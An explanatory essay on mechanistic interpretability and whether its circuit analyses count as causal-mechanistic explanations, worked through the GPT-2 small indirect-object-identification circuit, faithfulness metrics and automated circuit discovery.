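# Mechanistic interpretability as causal-mechanistic explanation of neural networks: its aims and limits

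## What it means to explain a neural network by its mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts of a trained neural network do and how they work together to produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program that turns input into output by a long series of arithmetic steps. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are weights, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts little by little until the outputs fit a body of data. No programmer chooses the weights, so the people who build a network can read every number in it and still not know how the network works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers and users keep discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, in large models years after training. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of mechanistic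 interpretability, defines the field's task as translating the inner computations of networks into algorithms that people can understand.

Interpretability researchers often present their results as causal-mechanistic explanations, like those biologists give of cells and brains. Judging that claim takes some knowledge of how a network computes and of what philosophers of science require of a mechanism.

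### From input to output in a transformer

Nearly all work on language concerns transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. These transformers predict how a text continues. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each of the model's layers, one after another, then adds to every token's vector. Finally, the model multiplies the last token's vector by another table of weights and converts the result into the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

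Elhage and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts it in one line. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector h for a given token after layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and f(l) that of its feed-forward part. The stream does no processing of its own. Each component reads from it and adds a result back in, and according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) it is the only channel through which the components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions.

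Attention heads move information from one token to another. For each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, uses the scores to form a weighted sum of what it reads at those positions, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that this calculation splits into two parts, one that determines where the head reads from and one that determines what it copies. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function (one common choice turns negative values into zero). It then multiplies a vector of fixed direction by the result and adds it to the stream. Neurons, heads and whole layers are components, meaning parts that a researcher can study and alter separately. A component's activation is the number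 or list of numbers it produces for a given input.

A transformer without any layers could only go straight from a token to a prediction, so at best it could learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Attention lets a model use longer patterns. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model can predict "B", and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how induction heads make this possible. Some heads find an earlier "A", in combination with others that attend to the token after it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models that had attention heads and no neurons, but only in those with at least two layers of attention.

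Anyone with access to the weights can write down all of this arithmetic exactly. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that even a complete description, written as one enormous composite function, would be useless for explaining what the network does in a specific context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for trying to settle what a model can do by pointing out that it merely predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. Both statements are true of every language model, regardless of its abilities.

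Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, explains the difficulty by comparing a neural network to a compiled program. Compiling a program strips out the names and structure that made it readable and leaves instructions that act on locations in memory. The network's weights correspond to those instructions, its activations to the contents of memory, and its architecture to the processor. A reader can't interpret an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a positive weight between two neurons shows that activity in one raises activity in the other, but this doesn't help until somebody works out what each neuron responds to.

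The comparison with programs also gives a reason for hope. Nobody could understand a large program by trying every possible input, since the number of inputs grows exponentially with their size. Programmers can still understand it because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description, even when there are hundreds of billions of them. Olah infers that understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program. It looks harder in one respect, because a program's memory usually divides into bytes that each hold one thing, whereas the residual stream has no natural divisions. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every table of weights that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual entries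 of the stream's vector therefore have no fixed meaning, and researchers have to find the meaningful units.

### Features and circuits

The search for those units began with networks that classify images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied one such network, InceptionV1, and proposed that its basic units are features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and sometimes that direction is a single neuron. The weights between features join them into circuits, which are small enough to study in detail.

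Their best-supported example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Images that the researchers optimised to excite such a neuron showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. When they rotated those photographs, the neuron's response gradually faded and the next neuron in the family began to respond. The weights were consistent with this behaviour. Each curve neuron receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer below, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. The researchers then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. This is a demanding test because a wrong account would be unlikely to pass it. They still could not rule out that something else occasionally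 excites the neurons, and they did not understand the role of many small weights.

Other circuits are more elaborate. A car detector responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other over several layers and then feed into neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues stressed that such claims are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

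They also acknowledged weak points. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, which have nothing obvious in common. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by having features share neurons. The essay also proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It reported curve detectors in several image models, but called the evidence for this claim anecdotal.

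Researchers also have no settled definition of a feature. Olah wrote that defining it as a property people can put into words rules out features that humans do not understand. If any function of the input counts, the definition includes arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". Olah preferred to define features as whatever independent units a network's activations break down into, and conceded that this is fuzzier.

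The meaning of "circuit" changed slightly when the programme moved to language models. The term now usually refers to a set of components (often attention heads) and the connections between them that are thought to carry out a particular task. Researchers usually test a circuit by measuring how closely it reproduces the full model's performance on that task when run on its own.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

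A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because low air pressure causes both. Philosophers use this case to test theories of explanation. A fair amount of research on neural networks similarly finds correlations without showing what causes a network's output. For example, a researcher may train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property off a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property, but as Millière and Buckner stress, it does not follow that the network uses that information to produce its output.

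The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* traces recent debate to the deductive-nomological model, whose most influential statement came from the philosopher Carl Hempel. On this model, to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law and the particular circumstances. But "whenever the barometer drops sharply a storm follows, and it dropped sharply this morning" has this form and explains the storm no better than a correlation does. The barometer rule may not be a genuine law, since it fails whenever the instrument is broken. A law connecting storms with air pressure would at least name the right cause, but it still wouldn't explain why storms follow low pressure. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a law that merely describes a regularity does not explain it. For a language model, the rule "it continues a repeated pattern the way the pattern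 went before" allows one to deduce "B" from "ABABA", but leaves out everything that the heads do.

Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not change the weather, but lowering the air pressure over a whole region would make the needle fall and a storm more likely. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) builds a theory of causation on this contrast. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed.

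Only some interventions can show whether one thing causes another. If an experimenter pushes a barometer's needle down only when the air pressure is low, the needle and storms will stay correlated, although neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention on X as a "surgical" change, one that can affect Y only through X. Because intervening is itself a kind of causing, the theory cannot define causation in non-causal terms. Its defenders accept this, but hold that the theory still clarifies what a causal claim commits one to.

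Neural networks suit this way of thinking unusually well because a researcher can stop one partway through a calculation, change one activation, and let it continue. Nobody can set the air pressure over a region at will. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different input.

For philosophers of science, explaining a storm by its mechanism means saying how low pressure causes it, as well as that it does. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), the standard reference, defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from some starting condition to some end condition. In a storm, air flows towards the region of low pressure, rises and cools, and its water vapour condenses into cloud and rain. The air and vapour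 are the entities, and flowing, rising and condensing are the activities. The outcome depends on where and in what order these activities happen. If the account went directly from rising air to rain, it would have a gap that Machamer and colleagues call a missing arrow, a step for which nobody can name the activity. They also doubt that laws add much in biology, noting that biologists explain how proteins bind to DNA even though no law describes the regularities in that process.

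Later definitions differ in wording, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) finds the same four elements in the main ones: a phenomenon, parts, causal relations among the parts, and their organisation. The phenomenon comes first because it determines what belongs to the mechanism. A barometer in a storm's path, for example, is not part of the mechanism that produces rain. Function also depends on the phenomenon. Machamer and colleagues understand it as the role something plays in a mechanism, so asking what an attention head does means asking about its part in a particular behaviour. Philosophers disagree about the causal element. Machamer and colleagues explain it in terms of activities, while others, including Craver in later work, have adopted Woodward's interventionist account. Interpretability research leans towards Woodward in practice, since most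 of its causal evidence comes from interventions.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a mechanism: the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. For the sequence "ABABA", the function is to continue the pattern; the algorithm is to find the previous "A" and copy what came after it; and the implementation is a particular set of heads and weights or, one level further down, the chips that run them. Marr held that one can study the first level independently of the third. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, others think that a computational explanation must fit the details of the lower levels.

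### The dispute over the word "mechanistic"

By these standards, much of what is called mechanistic interpretability is not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term. The narrow technical sense covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a network's internals, causal or not. The other two senses are cultural. One refers to whatever a particular community of researchers produces, and the other to all interpretability research.

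The term's history explains the drift. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Saliency maps were then the dominant method for image models, but criticism of them was growing. In 2021 the programme turned to language models, which specialists in natural language processing had been analysing internally since at least 2016. These specialists had also held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside that field because they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and they published on blogs and forums that the specialists did not read. The specialists complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering old methods. By 2022, whether work counted as mechanistic had little to do with its technique. One popular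 guide to the field counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not a well-known paper that had used that technique to edit a model's factual knowledge.

Some researchers want to use "mechanistic" more narrowly, only for accounts that trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the early work. The account of induction heads would not qualify, for example, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. The broad usage is still current. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, for instance, include methods that only observe a network alongside those that intervene on it. This usage does little harm as a label for a field, but only the causal sense is useful for assessing an explanation, since a purely observational study may have found only something that correlates with the network's behaviour without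 causing it.

### Three questions about one network

Suppose someone trains a network to forecast storms from years of barometer readings. "How does it work?" may mean how this network turns a reading into a forecast, why training produced this network and not another, or how storms come about. An answer to one of these questions need not answer the others.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the first two for explanations in general. A constitutive explanation shows how a system's parts give it some capacity. An etiological explanation shows how the system came to have that capacity, as when psychologists explain how children develop the ability to recall past events. Explanations in terms of circuits are constitutive. Explaining why the forecasting network has its circuits would require examining the data and the training procedure, perhaps by retraining the network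 with one of them changed.

The third question concerns the target system, the part of the world that the data come from. The forecasting network's mechanism starts with the position of a needle and ends with a forecast, and it doesn't include air pressure. Pushing the needle down would change the forecast but not the weather, so researchers could trace every step inside the network without learning anything about why it rains.

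Few cases are so clear-cut, and writers in the field have not always distinguished the questions. Olah and colleagues described the circuits in InceptionV1 as "meaningful algorithms corresponding to facts about the world", and mentioned a hope that people might learn better ways of thinking about the world from models. Their example was a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. The network seems to use these neurons to find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such a feature, so the example shows that people can discover a useful visual cue by studying a network. A further argument is needed to get from such a cue to an explanation of how a protein folds or why a planet stays in its orbit.

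## How a component is assigned a function: one circuit worked through

A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does this. The model, a transformer from 2019, is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They assigned functions to 26 of the 144 heads. The result became the standard example of a circuit in a language model, and other researchers have been re-examining it since.

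### The behaviour and the measure

The task is called indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They wrote 15 sentence templates, such as "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and filled them at random with common names, places and objects. Half of the patterns have the first two names in the opposite order.

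They measured performance by the difference between the model's logits for "Mary" and "John", which is the first minus the second. Logits are the scores the model gives to every token before it converts them into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences, but that name's probability averaged only 49%, since a sentence like this can also continue with a word such as "the".

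The logit difference is a better guide than the probability to which components help the model choose between Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a head that raises the score of every name. Such a head helps the model produce a name but not choose between the two, so the logit difference excludes its effect.

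### Patching and ablation

The next step is to construct a contrasting input that changes only the information needed to solve the task. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name occurs twice, so there is no right answer.

Activation patching, in the form that Zhang and Nanda describe, takes three runs of the model. The researcher first runs the original ("clean") prompt and stores the activations. A second run uses a contrasting ("corrupted") prompt. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the right answer comes back, that component carries information that matters for it. The share of the effect that patching restores is

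(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −1 and the patched run 1. The share is then (1 + 1) / (3 + 1), so patching this one component restores half of the effect. A component that works against the right answer gets a negative share.

Ablation instead removes a component's contribution from a normal run. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but later components may depend on its usual level, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They replaced the activation with its average over the three-name sentences, calculated separately for each template. This mean ablation removes whatever varies between those sentences, such as which name a head passes on, and preserves whatever stays constant, such as the fact that it passes on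 a name. The resulting circuit can therefore explain how the model picks between two names, but not how the model predicts that a name should come next.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so its effect on the output may be direct or may pass through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate direct from indirect effects. They let one head's output from the three-name sentence reach a chosen receiver while holding all the other heads at their normal values. They started from the final scores and worked back, looking at each stage for the heads that feed into those they had already found.

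Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the scores. Three of them favoured "Mary". At the final "to", these heads gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. Attention patterns don't show what a head does with the information it reads, so the researchers also checked the heads' output. The more attention a head paid to a name, the more it raised that name's score. The researchers also ran names directly through the weights that determine what each head writes. The same name came out among the top five candidates in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

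Four heads in the middle layers help explain why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. A head's attention depends on how well a vector computed at the current token, the query, matches the vectors computed at earlier tokens, the keys. Path patching into the name movers' queries picked out these four heads, and patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to "John". They are called the S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence, John.

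The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where in the sentence it first stood. To separate them, the researchers built sentences in which one signal was reversed or scrambled and patched in the heads' outputs from those. The results fitted a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

In the formula, each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and a scrambled name counts as 0. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal difference. Position matters more than twice as much as identity, so the heads mainly pass on a pointer to the first "John". With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

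The pointer comes from heads active at the second "John". Some of them attend directly to the first "John". Others attend to the word after it, "went", where earlier heads have recorded the preceding token. These are the induction heads associated with the pattern "ABABA", though in this circuit they supply a position instead of predicting the next token. Altering the position signal in the output of both groups lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

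| Heads | Number | Active at | Attend mainly to | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | do the same by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
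| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | varies | mostly copy names if the name movers fail |

The backup heads came as a surprise. Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

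Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a finished circuit. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's, measured with every head outside the circuit ablated.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's performance to be close to the full model's. The circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. This measures behavioural faithfulness, which concerns only outputs. It does not test whether the steps of the explanation match the network's own steps (explanatory faithfulness).

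Completeness is harder to pass. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits for the same task, either of which is enough. An account of just one would be perfectly faithful and would still miss half of what happens. The remedy is to ablate the same set of heads, K, in the circuit and in the full model, and to require that

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

stays small whatever K is. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Subsets drawn at random and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A search that built up K step by step to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect, so the circuit failed.

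Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be needed. For each head, there should be some set of other heads such that, once they are removed, also removing that head clearly changes the circuit's performance. Every head passed this test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A cruder circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It left out the negative and backup heads and some others, yet its gap from the full model was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Tests with random subsets quickly showed that it was incomplete. The step-by-step search, however, found gaps of similar size in both circuits.

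The paper also acknowledged gaps in the account itself. It did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or exactly how the position signal works. It also did not analyze the feed-forward layers. Ablating any single one after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how information about names moves between tokens, without explaining what the feed-forward layers do to that information. In a preliminary look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name.

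### How the results depend on the method

Zhang and Nanda repeated the search with several variants of simple activation patching, one head at a time. When they corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, they found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every variant found all three. The choice of corrupted tokens determines which information the experiment traces through the network.

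The choice of measure also affected which heads were found. In the version that swapped the second name, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a head that works against "Mary" could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two negative name movers went undetected when effects were measured by probability, but both were detected using the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

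Zhang and Nanda also tried adding random noise to the second "John" instead of replacing it, a common technique at the time. A head that normally helps detect the repetition then appeared to reduce performance, probably because the noise produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. The noise did disrupt the name movers' attention. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever possible. All the heads they detected already belonged to the published circuit, so the different methods gave incomplete lists of heads but no evidence for a different circuit.

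The 87% figure is more fragile. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated it, changing one choice at a time. The original test ablated whole heads. Ablating the connections between heads, which is closer to how the circuit is defined, gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model's did. Ablating heads at every token, instead of only at those outside the circuit, lowered the score. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging, instead of comparing the two averages, raised it. The order of the names also affected the score.

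The scores for individual sentences also varied widely around the average. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual sentences.

Better technique can't remove all of this sensitivity, because the choice of ablation helps define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights they compiled from a known program, so they knew how it worked. The only information the program uses from one connection in the transformer is each token's position. Replacing that connection's activation with zeros destroys the information and breaks the program, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Whether the connection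 belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether the circuit is meant to explain how the model works out positions. Likewise, zeros are appropriate for studying how GPT-2 comes to produce a name at all, and averages for studying only how it produces one name rather than another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice of measurement is part of the evidence for an interpretation. A faithfulness score means little unless the researchers report how they measured it.

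### Other wordings

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from under 1%. Adding a third "John" instead of a second "Mary" had no such effect. The prediction succeeded, although the researchers conceded that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing about the circuit.

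The three-step procedure does not account for the model's behaviour on some similar sentences. If both names occur twice, the procedure removes both and leaves no name to output. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary" over "John" with about 89% confidence, and that the circuit on its own favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. The circuit's logit difference was 0.895 times the model's on ordinary sentences, 1.285 times with two Marys and 2.586 times with three.

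This happens because of how the test isolates the circuit. The researchers ablate the inputs that its duplicate-token and induction heads receive from everywhere except the second "John". In the full model, those heads can also react to the repeated "Mary", which makes the choice harder. In the isolated circuit, they can only detect the repeated "John", and suppressing "John" always gives the right answer. The effect can't be seen on ordinary sentences, because "John" is the only name they repeat.

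Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. These circuits used all the original heads and added some connections, with 92% of the connections in common for sentences with two Marys and 85% for those with three. They concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair as a claim about which heads take part, but the three-step procedure still doesn't accurately describe what those heads do together, because the model solves sentences on which the procedure fails.

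The circuit can also change when a sentence is reworded. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence of this task. The circuits clustered by template and by the order of the names, although many of the signals passing between components recurred across templates. *Query Circuits* (2025) rephrased one sentence in several ways and allowed each circuit up to 500 connections. Only 66 connections appeared in all the circuits, one of which was averaged over 1,000 sentences. On this evidence, GPT-2 has a common core for the task, and the rest of the circuit varies with the wording. Because the published circuit comes from averages over 15 templates, it may not describe exactly what happens in any one sentence.

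Results on another task, subject-verb agreement, are mixed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found two groups of templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no connections. It suggested that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) was more encouraging. Activations taken from the circuit on one template could usually control the verb in another, and most changes to the sentence did no harm, although adding an adverb before the verb did.

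These two findings come from different tests. Comparing lists of important connections is stricter than moving activations from one sentence to another, because two circuits can differ in many connections and still pass on the same signal. The lists also vary for reasons unrelated to wording. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studied larger models asked to rate sentences, circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–70% of their connections on one task. Rewording the instruction left an overlap of 74.9%, so the new wording changed the circuit no more than a new sample did. Without such a baseline, a low overlap between templates is hard to interpret. Researchers have begun to include rewording in the search for circuits. *Beyond Patching* (2026) supplies paraphrases for eleven standard tasks, including 15 for each sentence of the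 Mary and John task.

### Automated circuit discovery

Tracing the circuit by hand took a lot of work, and later researchers have tried to automate it. The direct approach is to patch every connection in turn and keep the ones that matter, but this takes at least one run of the model per connection. An algorithm called ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection that barely affects the model's predictions. Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all the patches from a few runs, using the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in an activation. The response is rarely linear, so a refinement averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted input and the clean one. Other methods train a mask that switches off as many connections as possible while keeping the output the same.

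Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare these methods on four tasks, including this one. They noticed that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different things. Some wanted the components that help the model to answer correctly, while others wanted every component with an effect, including harmful ones such as the negative name movers. The benchmark scores the two separately. Both scores start from a fraction of the same form as the one for patching,

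f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The area under the resulting curve rewards small circuits that perform well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the full model, with 0 as the ideal.

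For GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, circuits chosen at random had a distance of 0.75. Circuits found by patching every connection had a distance of 0.02, and those found by attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 with a fraction of the computation. Methods that selected whole components instead of connections did much worse.

A low distance shows that a circuit behaves like the model. It is harder to show that the circuit contains the right connections. To test this, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve the task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They scored each method on how well it ranked the true connections above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guesswork. The best variant of attribution patching scored 0.81. Patching every connection, the best method on GPT-2, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have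 given it too few examples because it is so slow. It also tests each connection alone, so it can miss the effects of patching several at once.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that later entries to the benchmark made further gains by combining the scores of several methods or by discarding connections whose effect changes sign from one sample of the data to another. Results on GPT-2 small improved from 0.03 to 0.02, so this task no longer distinguishes good methods from very good ones. But on multiple-choice questions in a larger model, the entry that discarded unstable connections had a distance of 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

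The circuit is now so well known that it is also a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research, since a system that appears to rediscover it may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 could describe the circuit when asked, including the numbers of particular heads, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

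### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small occasionally gets the task wrong, and an explanation of its behaviour should cover those cases too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) collected 884 errors from 100,000 sentences. Under mean ablation, the published circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit chose the correct name. Circuits found by automated methods also failed to reproduce most of the errors, matching between 11.4% and 41.7% of them, even though the search had aimed to match the model's whole output and not just its correct answers.

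Errors are rare in this task, so a circuit can fail to reproduce most of them and still have an excellent average. They also tend to be close calls, so a small disturbance could change the answer. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing errors with equally close correct answers, and the gap remained.

They then looked for what the circuit was missing. They restored the output of certain omitted heads at 63 combinations of head and position. On new sentences, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind never raised the share of errors reproduced above 41.3%.

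Many of the recovered errors depended on the object being given. The researchers took sentences with phrases such as "gave a bone to" and replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with the corresponding information for "snack". The circuit then gave the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. In 68 of those cases, the correction disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, so much of the object's influence passes through heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. The object John gives therefore affects whom the model names as the recipient, but the procedure of finding names and dropping the repeated one omits this effect.

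## The view that circuits are mechanisms in the biologist's sense

A physiologist explains how the heart moves blood by identifying its chambers, valves and muscle, working out what each does, and showing how they act together. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should explain trained networks in the same way. They hold that once a network is complex enough, people will learn more by studying it as biologists study an organism than by treating it as a designed artefact.

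### From single cases to the whole system

Kästner and Crook object to the usual strategy in explainable AI, the wider field that develops tools to make automated decisions understandable. Each tool is designed to answer one kind of question in one kind of setting. For example, a popular method called LIME approximates a single classification with a simple linear model to show which features of the input mattered most. Other methods identify what a person would have had to change in an application to get a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these tools serve their purposes well, but deny that any number of such answers can explain how a network turns inputs into outputs. Without that explanation, it is hard to predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar input.

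Their main example is CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness. A tool that highlights the influential part of the picture would pick out the label but would not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text. A written word can therefore have much the same effect on the model as the object it names, which explains the mistake and lets people predict others like it.

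The example supports a narrower conclusion than Kästner and Crook draw. The neurons explain one weakness, and researchers could find them without understanding CLIP as a whole. Still, people who know about such neurons can anticipate failures that have not yet appeared in testing.

To explain a whole system, Kästner and Crook recommend three strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks an ability into simpler sub-tasks, localisation assigns each sub-task to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. They illustrate all three with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a circuit that spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers who studied it sorted neurons into families by what excites them, then followed the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. Simple edge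 filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors of lines and early curves, and these combine into curve detectors. To check whether the neurons had only learned a list of particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial images, and the neurons responded to curves of any colour or fill. The researchers recomposed the circuit by setting its weights by hand.

The Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small fits the same pattern, but its recomposition was weaker. Wang and colleagues ran the circuit on its own with the model's weights, so they did not need to know how each head works.

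Kästner and Crook argue that neural networks are easier to study than brains, because researchers know every weight and can carry out any intervention exactly. Neuroscientists' failure to explain the brain after decades of work therefore need not discourage interpretability researchers. Kästner and Crook also worry less than some critics about the size of large models, because patterns such as families of curve neurons recur within a network, so nobody has to examine billions of parameters one at a time. They concede that the work is expensive and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

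In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues agree that the field is looking for mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, but they warn against neglecting behaviour. Studies of edge cases and breakdowns help establish what a mechanism has to explain. Zhang and colleagues, for example, discovered the influence of the object John gives away only because they had collected sentences that GPT-2 got wrong.

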